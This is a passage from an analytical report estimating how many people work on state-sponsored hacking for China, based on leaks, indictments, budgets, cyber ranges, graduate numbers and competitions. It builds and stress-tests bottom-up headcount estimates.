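Tenders, job advertisements and company websites also reveal cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people practise attack and defence. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. It examined five ranges with ties to the military or the security services. The evidence for one of these, Zhejiang Lab, included job advertisements for staff who could build ranges.

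A register of ranges shows where training takes place and which institutions work together, but the number of ranges is a poor guide to the number of hackers. Most ranges consist of virtual machines, which cost little to add, so a large range does not necessarily have many users. Many users are defenders or students. At a 2021 competition on a range in Chengdu, more than 30 teams fought over simulated power, water and transport systems. According to the company that supplies many of China's ranges, participants included public utilities as well as the PLA.

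The link to attackers has since become clearer. LABScon's *Simulation Meets Reality* (2025), a conference presentation, found that i-Soon, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech all provide range services. In all three cases, the US government had indicted or sanctioned people or companies over links to hacking. In February 2026 The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* described Expedition Cloud, a platform for practising on copies of real networks in countries around the South China Sea. A "reconnaissance group" maps the network, then an "attack group" breaks in. The files specify no role for defenders and do not identify the customer. The military, the police or the MSS could have ordered the platform, and its developer may have sold it to more than one of them.

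### Budgets

China's published budgets are far too general to show how much it spends on hacking, so outsiders can't use them to put an upper limit on the number of people it pays to do it. The government proposed 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion) for defence in 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%*). CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that the 2025 budget has no detailed national breakdown, only a few categories of central spending such as defence and public security.

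China's official internal security spending was 1.44 trillion yuan in 2022, and most of it had nothing to do with hacking. The total covers the police, courts, prosecutors, justice ministry and paramilitary People's Armed Police, with over half going to the Ministry of Public Security system. Local governments paid 86 percent, which reports citing only central spending leave out. *Ministry of Public Security 2022 Budget*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 51 bodies under the ministry, including research and teaching units. However, a provincial police bureau that hired hackers would normally pay for them from local funds.

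Even the totals can be hard to find. According to a Jamestown Foundation article, the finance ministry did not directly state national domestic security spending for 2017. The article calculated the amount from a percentage in a chart label, then checked it against the previous year's spending and data from 18 provinces and regions.

The MSS and the defence ministry are the only two of 26 cabinet-level departments that don't publish their budget documents, according to CSET's *Chinese State Council Budget Tracker*. The official internal security total also leaves out the MSS, so subtracting spending on the police, courts and other listed bodies from that total would not reveal the MSS's budget.

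Subtracting every known item from total government spending would not give a useful estimate of the MSS's budget, because the errors would be too large. The 2025 budget set spending at 29.7 trillion yuan. A 1 percent error in the known items would be about 300 billion yuan, over a third of what the entire police system received in 2022. The remainder would also include any other secret spending. There appears to be no serious public estimate of the MSS's budget or of its spending on hacking.

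### Records that foreigners can no longer see

All these methods depend on access to Chinese websites. As early as 2013, Mandiant found no Chinese government page that mentioned both the Second Bureau and Unit 61398. It relied instead on forum posts and résumés that Google had indexed, and it expected censors to remove them.

Access has become much worse since then. Foreigners lost access to the company database Qichacha, the academic database CNKI and the financial data service Wind in 2022 and 2023, according to *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026). Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official government websites through connections in 14 countries, and more than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10 percent of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, and most of the other failures were due to slow or badly connected networks.

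In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for measures to stop state secrets leaking through "data aggregation", the combining of records that are harmless on their own. Recorded Future located Unit 61419 this way, by combining antivirus orders, a power-cut notice and a lawsuit.

Researchers have got around some of the restrictions by connecting through Chinese internet addresses or buying restricted data from sellers on the shopping site Taobao, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). But a count of tenders may now fall simply because fewer are visible. Probasco and colleagues didn't cite individual documents, partly because the documents were sensitive. The documents are also no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the work.

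Large studies are still possible. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The collection excludes classified contracts and lacks some from early 2023, so it is unsuitable for estimating total spending. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, used more than 3,800 records to trace 374 companies in the supply network. The buyers included cyber warfare units. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on contracts from as recently as January 2026, so recent records are still available.

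These studies cover purchases and suppliers. None gives a headcount for a hacking unit, but they can show what such units want to do. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province seeking a cyber range connected to models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick had thousands of documents, but they write that their data give only "limited visibility" into the PLA's offensive cyber capabilities.

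## Contractor staff and budgets from leaks and court documents

A hacking company's internal files sometimes show how many people it employs, which tenders and job advertisements seldom do. The best-documented contractor is i-Soon, which had around 100 employees. Its files appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2024, and in March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against two MPS officers and eight people who had worked at i-Soon. There is much less evidence on other contractors. Combined with the earlier estimates for the military, the evidence on contractors suggests that between 6,500 and 97,000 people work on intrusions for the Chinese state, with a middle estimate of about 20,000.

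### i-Soon's staff

Counts of i-Soon's employees range from about 70 to 130. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* gives roughly 70, and Malachiński gives 72. Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, estimates around a hundred people from chats between the company's two co-founders, but also found about 130 different names on the leaked staff lists. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon had over 100 employees at certain times. These figures could all be right for different dates, and the lists may include people who had left.

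It is harder to tell how many of i-Soon's employees worked on intrusions. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed a sales presentation in which i-Soon claimed to have more than 70 people in its hacking teams alone. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) lists a security research team, three "penetration teams" and a basic support team. A total staff of 72 would leave almost nobody to run the company or sell its products, yet its subsidiaries in Yunnan and Jiangsu seem to have consisted mostly of sales and technical support staff. Either the company had more than 72 employees or the presentation exaggerated. Seventy people would be 70 percent of a staff of 100, or 54 percent of a staff of 130.

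Far fewer of them were skilled. In a March 2022 chat that Bernsen quotes, an engineer wrote that only four or five people in the department could break into systems. If each of the three penetration teams had five such people, i-Soon would have had 15 capable operators, or 15 percent of a staff of 100. The department the engineer meant may have been larger or smaller than one team, so this is only a rough lower estimate.

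Job titles also don't reliably show who carries out intrusions. Prosecutors charged eight employees: the chief executive, the chief operating officer, the sales director, the heads of research, infrastructure and one penetration team, and two others. Four allegedly carried out intrusions themselves, including the head of infrastructure, whom an analyst working from an organisation chart would probably count as support. That proportion can't be applied to the whole company, because prosecutors chose people they had evidence against.

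A staff list also misses people who work outside the company. According to the indictment, one defendant sent phishing emails to about 63 accounts at the US Commerce Department and one of its agencies in May 2018, after leaving i-Soon. In late 2022, the chief operating officer, who had also left, allegedly tried to sell the MSS access to South Korean foreign ministry mailboxes that an associate had broken into. An FBI alert (2025) describes freelance hackers working alongside companies in this market, and they would not appear on any company's payroll.

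The leak also provides one of the few real figures for the size of a tracked group. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) connected the company to RedHotel, RedAlpha and Poison Carp, and concluded that they were probably teams within it. Analysts had considered them separate groups because their methods differed so much. If 70 people worked in those three teams, the average was about 23. At that size, the 44 or so Chinese groups on MITRE's list would have about 1,000 people. But one small company is a poor guide to the size of military groups.

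### Prices, wages and revenue

i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to the indictment, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in $55,000, while other ministries were worth less (SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes the price list). Many of the hackers seem to have earned the equivalent of about $1,000 a month, as CPO Magazine reported. A single $10,000 mailbox would therefore pay one hacker for ten months.

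At those wages, i-Soon could hire another operator very cheaply, but qualified staff were in short supply, according to employee chats described by the BfV. Employees also discussed stagnant pay and intense competition. i-Soon sometimes broke into networks without a government request and then looked for a buyer. In one case, it offered clients a sample of data about NATO's secretary general, but they were not interested.

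i-Soon's chief executive claimed revenue of 70 million yuan ($9.7 million) for 2021, but prosecutors wrote that the company generated tens of millions of dollars that year and that its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. With 100 employees, the chief executive's figure comes to $97,000 per employee. Even $20 million, the low end of the prosecutors' claim, would mean $200,000 per employee, which is hard to reconcile with a company that paid badly and struggled to find buyers. Someone may have confused yuan with dollars, since 70 million yuan is "tens of millions" of yuan, but prosecutors may also have had better records.

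Neither figure shows how many intrusions the company carried out. Revenue of $9.7 million would equal sales of 129 mailboxes at the highest price or 970 at the lowest, but i-Soon also sold software and training. Adding up many contractors' revenue could also count some money twice, because they buy from one another. Defense One (2024) found technology companies among the customers in i-Soon's contract table, including one in Shaanxi that paid $22,800 for a "data acquisition service". If that company resold the data to the police, both companies' revenue would include money from the police.

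i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. That is more than two bureaus for every five employees, so it can't have supplied each one with a standing team. Some bureaus had hackers of their own. i-Soon sold them platforms for phishing and cracking passwords, and trained MPS employees to hack without its help. An estimate based on contractors alone would miss these officers.

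### How reliable the i-Soon files are

The files are almost certainly genuine. Dake Kang, an Associated Press reporter, visited i-Soon's office in Chengdu, where employees said the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked. Security Boulevard's *PRC State Hacking* (2024) quotes Kang's confirmation that the leak was real. Recorded Future also matched internet addresses and malware screenshots in the files to known hacking operations.

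Some numbers in the leaked documents may not be accurate. HarfangLab found no sign of tampering but warned that somebody could have removed or altered documents, and that much of the collection is sales material. The claim of more than 70 hackers comes from such material, and a company selling its services has a reason to exaggerate the size of its team. The engineer's complaint about having four or five capable people is more believable because it was private, though an overworked employee might understate the number.

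The indictment supports the leak's account of the two founders and the approximate number of staff, but investigators could have used the leaked files, so it may not be fully independent evidence. It is also an accusation rather than a verdict. A Chinese government spokesperson denied any links to the activities described in the leak.

### Knownsec

Knownsec is a much larger security company, and the evidence about its hacking is weaker. More than 12,000 internal files appeared online in late 2025. Costello (2026), in *The KnownSec Files*, describes them as "purportedly" from the company, and KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* is similarly cautious. GitHub no longer hosts the files, and few people downloaded them before they were removed. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) is based on images of 65 documents selected by someone else, about half a percent of the collection.

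*Inside the Knownsec Leak*, a blog post by the security vendor Xcitium, puts Knownsec's staff at more than 900. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of them work on intrusions. KELA describes Knownsec as a commercial innovator in public and a secret contractor for the MPS and other agencies. According to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* (2025), the leak looked "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's, though a sample of the files contained evidence of reconnaissance in 28 countries.

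Knownsec would have 45 people working on intrusions if they made up 5 percent of its 900 employees, and 450 if they made up half, which is more than four times i-Soon's entire staff. i-Soon's 70 percent share would be a poor assumption for Knownsec, which sells ordinary security products to ordinary customers.

### Integrity Technology, the Salt Typhoon companies and QTFY

Integrity Technology is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, so it has to publish accounts. Audited accounts are more reliable than leaked files for a company's total staff and revenue, and the staff total sets an upper limit on how many employees could be hacking. But a company has no reason to report intrusions as a separate business, so the share of staff who worked on them is unknown. Malachiński links Integrity Technology to the application that managed the Raptor Train relay network. A few engineers could maintain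 such an application while most of their colleagues built cyber ranges or trained defenders.

In August 2025 American and allied agencies linked the companies Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie to Salt Typhoon. The agencies gave no staff numbers, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the accusation. The research group Natto Thoughts has mapped connections between hackers and front companies, according to Bitter Winter's *Who Is Salt Typhoon*. If any of the three companies is a front, its registered employees may have little to do with the people who broke into the telephone networks. The hackers could be MSS officers or another contractor's staff, whom an analyst may already have counted.

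The hackers known as QTFY worked through a front company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. In *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, Kapko (2026) reports that they included former members of China's military and had been active for more than eight years when American authorities seized three of their domains in August 2026. They had broken into NASA, the Federal Reserve and several government departments. Their scanning tool contained more than 200 exploits and processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. That rate, about 23 tasks a second, reflects automation rather than staff numbers.

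The evidence on QTFY comes from an FBI agent's affidavit, which persuaded a court to authorise the seizures. The FBI had been investigating since at least 2019, so its account is probably well informed, but the hackers' side has not challenged it in court. The public account does not include the number of staff or their jobs. Most people at a front company presumably work on the operation it hides, but this one could have had ten staff or two hundred.

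### A bottom-up estimate

A simple formula combines these pieces:

*total = (companies × average staff × share working on intrusions) + state employees*

Here "working on intrusions" includes toolmakers and infrastructure staff as well as operators. The company count starts from the 171 private companies on Malachiński's map and excludes the 19 front companies, because their hackers may already be on the state's payroll. The low and high inputs are both guesses. The low one assumes that only about a third of the 171 take part in intrusions, and the high one assumes that the map missed about two-thirds of the real total.

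The low and middle inputs for average staff come from i-Soon. The high input, 180, assumes that one company in ten is the size of Knownsec and the rest are the size of i-Soon. The share of staff also comes from i-Soon: 15 percent from the engineer's remark, 70 percent from the sales presentation, and 40 percent as a rough midpoint. The 15 percent share counts only capable operators, so the low total covers a narrower group than the other two.

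The military inputs start from the 10,900 people that the IISS percentage implies for the PLA's offensive units. The low input is half that number, to exclude managers and other support staff. The high input is the 30,000 military "cyberspies" in the FBI's classified 2010 report. No published source gives the number of hackers in the MSS or the police, so the table uses assumed figures of 10, 50 or 100 hackers for each of i-Soon's 43 customer bureaus.

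| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 60 | 171 | 500 | Malachiński, with guesses for low and high |
| Average staff | 72 | 100 | 180 | Malachiński, Bernsen, Xcitium |
| Share working on intrusions | 15% | 40% | 70% | Bernsen, midpoint, BfV |
| **Contractors** | **650** | **6,800** | **63,000** | The three rows above, multiplied |
| **Military** | **5,450** | **10,900** | **30,000** | IISS percentage, 2010 FBI report |
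| **MSS and police** | **430** | **2,150** | **4,300** | 43 bureaus, assumed staff |
| **Total** | **6,500** | **20,000** | **97,000** | Rounded |

The low and high totals are unlikely because each requires every input to be wrong in the same direction. The estimate leaves out militias, universities and freelancers.

China could afford the wages for even the high estimate of 63,000 contract hackers. At $1,000 a month each, they would total about $756 million a year, well under 1 percent of China's official internal security spending in 2022. Other companies may pay much more than i-Soon, but China could probably afford that too. The supply of capable people is more likely to limit the number of hackers.

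### Which input drives the result

Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows how much each one matters.

| Input changed | Total at low value | Total at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff | 14,000 | 39,000 | 25,000 |
| Number of companies | 15,000 | 33,000 | 18,000 |
| Share working on intrusions | 16,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 |
| Average company staff | 18,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
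| MSS and police staff | 18,000 | 22,000 | 4,000 |

The number of military hackers has the largest effect on the estimate, and leaks from private companies don't make that number more accurate. The number of companies has the second-largest effect. But when all three contractor inputs change together, the contractor total varies almost a hundredfold, because errors in the inputs multiply.

The MSS and the police appear to matter least to the estimate only because the range assumed for them is narrow. i-Soon's 43 customers are a minimum for the number of bureaus that might have hackers, since China has many more city-level police bureaus. Malachiński notes that the MSS's provincial offices employ far more people than its headquarters. If 200 bureaus had 50 hackers each, the middle total would rise from 20,000 to almost 28,000. A leaked staff list from one provincial MSS department would improve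 the estimate more than another leak from a company like i-Soon.

### Companies that leak or face charges

Companies whose files leak may well be unusually careless. Kang walked straight into i-Soon's office and thought it was probably not China's best hacking operation. Bernsen found that i-Soon lacked the talent to compete on its own in the Tianfu Cup, a leading Chinese hacking competition, and bought some software flaws from other firms. A more careful contractor might have fewer people, better pay and a higher proportion of skilled operators. Applying i-Soon's proportions to such a company could overstate its staff and understate its abilities.

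Leaks and court documents also over-represent large companies. A company with 100 employees has ten times as many potential leakers as one with 10, and probably leaves more traces for investigators. Suppose there are 90 companies with 10 people each and 10 with 100 each. The average company has 19 people, but if the chance of a leak is proportional to staff, the average company that leaks has 57, three times as many. If i-Soon is three times the average size for the same reason, the middle estimate for contractors falls from 6,800 to about 2,300.

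American prosecutors need evidence of a crime under American law, so companies that hack only Asian governments or dissidents inside China are less likely to appear in an indictment. Leaks may also be selective. SentinelOne thought that whoever released the i-Soon files had chosen them to embarrass the company, which could make complaints about bad pay and weak skills seem more typical than they were.

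Such evidence may also become scarcer. After the i-Soon leak, the Chinese government extended its secrecy rules to cover data about government contracts, according to the BfV. But investigators are finding more private companies that run networks for Chinese hackers, according to a researcher who spoke to Kapko and works at Lumen Technologies, which helped with the QTFY seizures. Some of these companies had operated for years before they were exposed, so the number of known companies will probably keep rising even if the real number does not.

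### Comparison with the officials' totals

The middle estimate of 20,000 is well below the roughly 50,000 that Wray's fifty-to-one claim implies. But 171 companies of i-Soon's size would employ about 17,000 people, including sales staff, and adding the PLA's reported 60,000 cyber personnel brings the total to 77,000, not counting MSS officers or police. Wray's claim therefore fits a broad definition of "hackers" better than a narrow one.

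The bottom-up range can't confirm the officials' figures, because it partly depends on them. Its middle military input is a percentage of the reported 60,000, and its high one comes from the FBI. Only the contractor part uses substantially different evidence, and it is best compared with the 150,000 private-sector experts in the FBI's 2010 report. To employ that many experts, China would have needed 1,500 companies the size of i-Soon if all their employees were hackers, or 3,750 if 40 percent were, which is the middle assumption.

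## Graduates and competitions as a measure of capacity

China's universities train about 30,000 cybersecurity specialists a year, and some of them later work for the state's hacking forces. Using graduate numbers to measure those forces' capacity requires estimating how many graduates acquire practical skills, take a job with a state body or contractor, work on intrusions there, and stay. Public figures cover little beyond the number of graduates, so any estimate of people in service depends on guesses about the later steps.

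### The Wuhan centre

The best-known training project is the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan, a 40-square-kilometre campus where construction began in 2017. According to CSET's *China's National Cybersecurity Center*, its first class of 1,300 students was due to graduate in 2022, and policymakers hoped to reach 2,500 graduates a year. CSET could not tell how long reaching that number would take.

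The campus also has a centre that offers short courses and certificates to early- and mid-career professionals. It has room for 6,000 trainees a month, or more than 70,000 a year. CSET calculates that the whole campus could train over 500,000 professionals in a decade, but at most about 25,000 of them would graduate from its degree programmes. Many of the others would already have security jobs, so the courses would improve their skills without enlarging the workforce. Someone who took three courses could also count three times in the total.

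A separate university on the Wuhan base was due to start enrolling students in autumn 2026. Global Times describes it as China's first stand-alone university for cybersecurity. Its first intake appears to be only 100 students (CNR, 2026). Dunne writes in *China prepares to open university exclusively dedicated to cybersecurity* that the university will train people for government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and central state-owned companies. Its four majors are artificial intelligence, data science, software engineering and computer science, so a count of only degrees with "cybersecurity" in the name would miss all its graduates.

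### Certified schools and national output

The government also certifies selected universities as "world-class cybersecurity schools". *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, 2021) lists 11 of them, seven certified in 2017 and four in 2019. One is the PLA's Information Engineering University. The latest round has 16, according to Yu, a reporter in Hunan, and universities must compete for the title again every five years.

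The number of certified schools rose from 11 to 16 because the organisers decided to admit more universities. A newly certified school may have taught just as many students before, so the increase does not mean that the number of graduates rose by almost half. The Social Cyber Institute describes one Chinese school of cyber engineering with about 240 undergraduates, 200 master's students and 30 doctoral students a year. If all 16 certified schools were that size, together they would have about 7,500 students a year, though anyone who stayed on for a master's degree would count twice.

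Counts of all the institutions that teach cybersecurity vary even more. Yu reports that over 200 universities offer cybersecurity majors. Huanqiu's *全球网络安全人才缺口达480万 高校应如何培养?* (2025) cites a 2025 industry report that counted 792 institutions, or 27.1 percent of the total. That percentage implies a total of about 2,900, so the higher count probably includes vocational colleges.

The national figure of 30,000 a year comes from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents*, where "live-fire" means practical skill in attack and defence. Wu, Zou and Chen (2024) give the same figure in *On cultivation of cybersecurity and safety talents and responsible developers*, but they may have repeated an old number. They also put the yearly supply of workers from all information-related fields at up to 1.5 million. State recruiters can hire from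 that larger group too, so 30,000 is not an upper limit.

### From graduates to people in service

The hiring formula for a stable unit also works for graduates, with one more input:

*people in service = graduates per year × share recruited × average years of service*

If the Wuhan centre met its target of 2,500 graduates a year, and 5 percent of them joined the hacking forces and stayed for ten years on average, it would supply 125 recruits a year and eventually 1,250 people in service. But even if every class after the first had met the target, the centre would have produced only 11,300 graduates by the end of 2026, and 5 percent of them is 565.

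The next table keeps the ten years of service and changes the share recruited. All the shares are invented.

| Share recruited | From Wuhan's 2,500 graduates a year | From 30,000 graduates nationally |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 60,000 |

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real share. Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, but the share is by far the least certain. If people stayed for five years instead of ten, the totals would halve, whereas a 20 percent share gives a total twenty times as large as a 1 percent share. Someone who already believed that the PLA had 60,000 cyber personnel could make the estimate appear to confirm that figure by choosing 20 percent.

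The formula is more useful in reverse, as a check on other estimates. If each person served ten years, the middle estimate of 20,000 people working on intrusions would require 2,000 recruits a year, or about 7 percent of the country's cybersecurity graduates. That seems possible. The high estimate of 97,000 would require 9,700 a year, or almost a third of those graduates, which is hard to believe unless the state hires heavily from other computing courses. Graduate numbers therefore make the high estimate somewhat less likely, but they can't help in choosing between 20,000 and the low estimate of 6,500.

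Degrees were an even worse guide in the past. Chinese universities offered few dedicated programmes when the country's early hacker groups were learning through real operations, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London think tank. A count of graduates would have missed nearly all of them. Some of today's graduates may be taking jobs that self-taught hackers would once have filled.

### Hacking competitions

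Competitions are better evidence of practical skill than degrees. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security problems or break into each other's systems to find hidden pieces of data. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) found 129 such contests and similar events in China since 2004, 54 of them annual. Most of the annual ones attract between a few hundred and 2,000 participants. The largest, the Wangding Cup run by the MPS, has drawn more than 35,000 in a year.

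Cary and Benincasa warn that their totals count participations, not people. If a team of ten enters twice and replaces two members in between, 12 people have taken part but are counted as 20. Where organisers reported only the number of teams, they assumed four people in each, and they filled in missing years with averages. The totals also include many defenders. Hospital IT staff and specialists in industrial control systems, for example, each have their own national contest.

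Contests can also supply software flaws. Rules from 2018 require organisers and participants to report the flaws they find to the public security authorities. SentinelOne's *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)* states that the MSS in Jiangsu received flaws from the Tianfu Cup. The state can therefore gain capacity from a contest without recruiting anyone, and a few top competitors may be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

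*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study for ETH Zurich, examines how contests and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) support Chinese hacking. A Lawfare commentary on the study describes contests, universities, contractors and intelligence agencies as parts of a fairly well integrated system that China built more deliberately than the United States built its own. This makes it likely that the state finds good candidates, but doesn't show how many it hires.

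### Routes into the MSS, the PLA and contractors

Cary told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2022 that most Chinese universities probably just teach. A smaller number have close ties to the security services. At Xidian University, the MSS's Guangdong bureau helps run a graduate degree. Bureau employees mentor the students, who work on technical problems the bureau needs to solve. The same bureau managed the contractors behind the hacking group APT3.

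The MSS also looks for talent through competitions. In 2016 its 13th Bureau and the Ministry of Education set up the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which attracted more than 300 universities in 2024. After the first contest, the organisers selected 90 students for a three-month closed training camp and then recommended some of them to companies in a trade association. Under the 2024 rules, semi-finalists go into a national talent database, though Cary and Benincasa could not establish whether it is in use.

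American prosecutors say a university professor in Hainan recruited students at campus hacking contests and offered bounties for software flaws. The MSS there later hired students to translate stolen documents. These translators would count as state hackers only under the broadest definition, so even an accurate figure for the share of students recruited would not give the number of operators.

In 2017 the PLA's Strategic Support Force signed an agreement with six universities and three state-owned defence companies. The universities would recommend promising students, and the partners would hold competitions from which the force could recruit the best entrants. The full text of the agreement is not public, and Cary gives no number of recruits. Old web pages from the Harbin Institute of Technology show that many of its cybersecurity graduates between 2008 and 2014 joined the PLA's 54th Research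 Institute. A tally from those pages might give the share of Harbin's graduates who were recruited, but that share would be too high for the whole country because state recruiters favour Harbin.

The MPS uses the Wangding Cup to find candidates for a talent programme. Contractors recruit too, and i-Soon held its own contest before its files leaked. Chinese media report that another security company, Beijing TopSec, trains PLA hackers. The company also teaches students at the Wuhan centre.

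Some students may carry out intrusions before anyone hires them. The Zhujian Cup, first held at the end of 2023, had 200 participants from 29 universities. They had to complete a political background check, promise secrecy, and agree to delete the data they took and the backdoors they left on target systems. Ordinary contests use simulated networks, where there would be no need for such promises. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target but found no conclusive proof. If the students did, they added to China's capacity for a weekend, but the formula for people in service would not count them.

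### "Into the hundreds of thousands"

In the CSIS commentary of May 2026, Shah claims that the talent pipeline into the MSS and the PLA reaches this scale. That is plausible if the pipeline includes everyone in training. With 30,000 graduates a year and four-year degrees, about 120,000 students would be enrolled at any time. Short courses at Wuhan could add up to 70,000 people a year, and competitors from industry could take the total past 200,000.

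The "pipeline" figure of 200,000 is very unlikely to be right as a count of people who end up in the MSS or the PLA, and most of the people it includes will never work for either. To keep 200,000 people in service for ten years each, the MSS and the PLA would need 20,000 recruits a year. That is two-thirds of each year's cybersecurity graduates, which would leave 10,000 for all the country's banks, hospitals, power companies and security firms. Recruiting from other computing courses would ease the problem, but nobody has published evidence of hiring on that scale.

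### What the shortage figures measure

Chinese sources also report an enormous shortage of cybersecurity workers. Wu and colleagues collected these estimates:

| Year | Estimated shortage |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 400,000 |
| 2017 | 700,000 |
| 2020 | 1.4 million |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.27 million |
| 2030 (forecast) | About 7 million |

The last forecast looks too high. The estimated shortage grows by about 13 percent a year between 2020 and 2027, and at that rate it would reach 4.7 million in 2030. To get close to 7 million, it would have to grow much faster, as it did from 2017 to 2020, when the estimate doubled.

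The shortage grows by roughly 270,000 people a year between 2020 and 2027, about nine times as many as universities train each year, so most of the increase must come from rising demand. Wu and colleagues compare the need for security workers to the need for doctors, but say that digital infrastructure grows much faster than a population of patients. By this reasoning, the shortage can grow even while universities train more people every year. The shortage figure also seems to measure how many workers China ought to have, which may be far more than employers are trying to hire.

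Some of the people who produced these figures benefit from reporting a large shortage. Integrity Technology, one of the white paper's three lead drafters, supplies the cyber ranges for at least 26 of the recurring contests that Cary and Benincasa found. A finding that China badly needs practical training is good for its business. Wu and colleagues use the shortage to argue for products that are secure by design, which is their field of research.

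The shortage could still weaken the hacking forces. CSET argues that it makes military recruitment harder and leaves fewer skilled people for offensive work. But a force of 20,000 needs only about 2,000 recruits a year, and the state can offer the best candidates money, status or interesting work.

China's shortage of security workers seems to be mainly a shortage of experienced ones. In 2021 the industry ministry found enough workers for routine operations and technical support but too few who understood both the business and the technology, the South China Morning Post reported. Demand had risen by 40 percent in a year. In the education ministry's white paper, only 8 percent of the IT and security managers surveyed thought their teams had all the practical attack and defence skills they needed. i-Soon also had too few qualified hackers, though ordinary ones were cheap. The shortage therefore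 reflects both growing demand and a real lack of skill, but the lack of skill probably limits the quality of China's hacking forces more than their size.

### Comparison with the United States

The United States also has a shortage of cybersecurity workers. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported more than half a million American vacancies, or about 1.5 for every 1,000 people. China's estimated shortage was about 1 per 1,000 people in 2020 and is forecast to reach 2.3 in 2027. The two countries' figures are not equivalent, because the American one counts jobs that employers want to fill and the Chinese one is an estimated shortage. Few people would conclude from the American vacancies that the NSA is short of hackers, and the same caution applies to China's state hacking forces.

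Graduate numbers are harder to compare, because many American security workers have general computer science degrees. Cary told the commission that American universities were not producing enough graduates with relevant degrees, while the Chinese white paper rated American cybersecurity training above other countries' in quantity and quality. Each side may be using the other's strength to argue for more spending at home.

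Outsiders know roughly what share of students the government recruits from one American scheme, CyberCorps, which gives students at 98 institutions scholarships in return for government service. When the NSF, the American science funding agency, renewed seven CyberCorps programmes in 2023, it reported that nearly all their previous students had found federal cybersecurity jobs. Outsiders would learn more about Chinese recruitment from a similar figure for Xidian's joint degree with the MSS than from the number of graduates from all 16 certified schools.

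Payments for software flaws are a rough way to compare countries' skill. Cary obtained data from a large American platform through which companies paid $44 million to researchers around the world in 2021. Researchers in the United States received 15 percent and those in China 10 percent, the second-largest share. The gap is wider per person, since China has four times as many people, but Chinese researchers may have had less reason to sell to foreign companies, particularly after Beijing began requiring them to report flaws to the government that year.

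## The few highly skilled people and the many routine operators

A handful of researchers find a large share of the software flaws that Chinese teams report to foreign companies. Other hacking work, such as phishing, watching dissidents' email and sorting stolen files, takes many people with ordinary skills. A headcount is therefore a fair guide to how much routine work China's hacking forces can do, but a poor guide to whether they can break into a well-defended network. Sharing narrows the gap between the two groups, because many operators can use flaws and tools that come from a few specialists.

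### A handful of flaw-finders

*From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) argues that the FBI's fifty-to-one claim obscures China's reliance on a small pool of elite researchers. It found that 27 percent of the flaws researchers reported to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023 came from China. Until 2020, teams at one company, Qihoo 360, submitted almost 70 percent of the Chinese reports on Android and 60 percent of those to Microsoft. Qihoo had at least 19 research teams, but only a few stood out.

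Even within those teams, a few people reported most of the flaws. According to Benincasa's longer study for ETH Zurich, Yuki Chen submitted 68 percent of the flaws that the 360 Vulcan team reported to Microsoft, and Guang Gong submitted nearly all of 360 Alpha's. Each team may have had more than 40 members. If Vulcan had 40, Yuki Chen reported about 80 times as many flaws to Microsoft as the average colleague. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because some colleagues may have studied other companies' products or helped with flaws reported under Chen's name.

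When researchers changed jobs, their old companies reported fewer flaws and their new ones reported more. Yuki Chen left Qihoo in 2020 with several teammates to found Cyber Kunlun, and Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply. From 2021 to 2023, Cyber Kunlun submitted over 40 percent of all Chinese reports to Microsoft. Chen alone accounted for 62 percent of those, or some 200 flaws, which was about a quarter of the Chinese total. Zinuo Han's move from Qihoo to the phone maker OPPO had a similar effect on Android reports. American sanctions on Qihoo probably also contributed to the decline in its reports.

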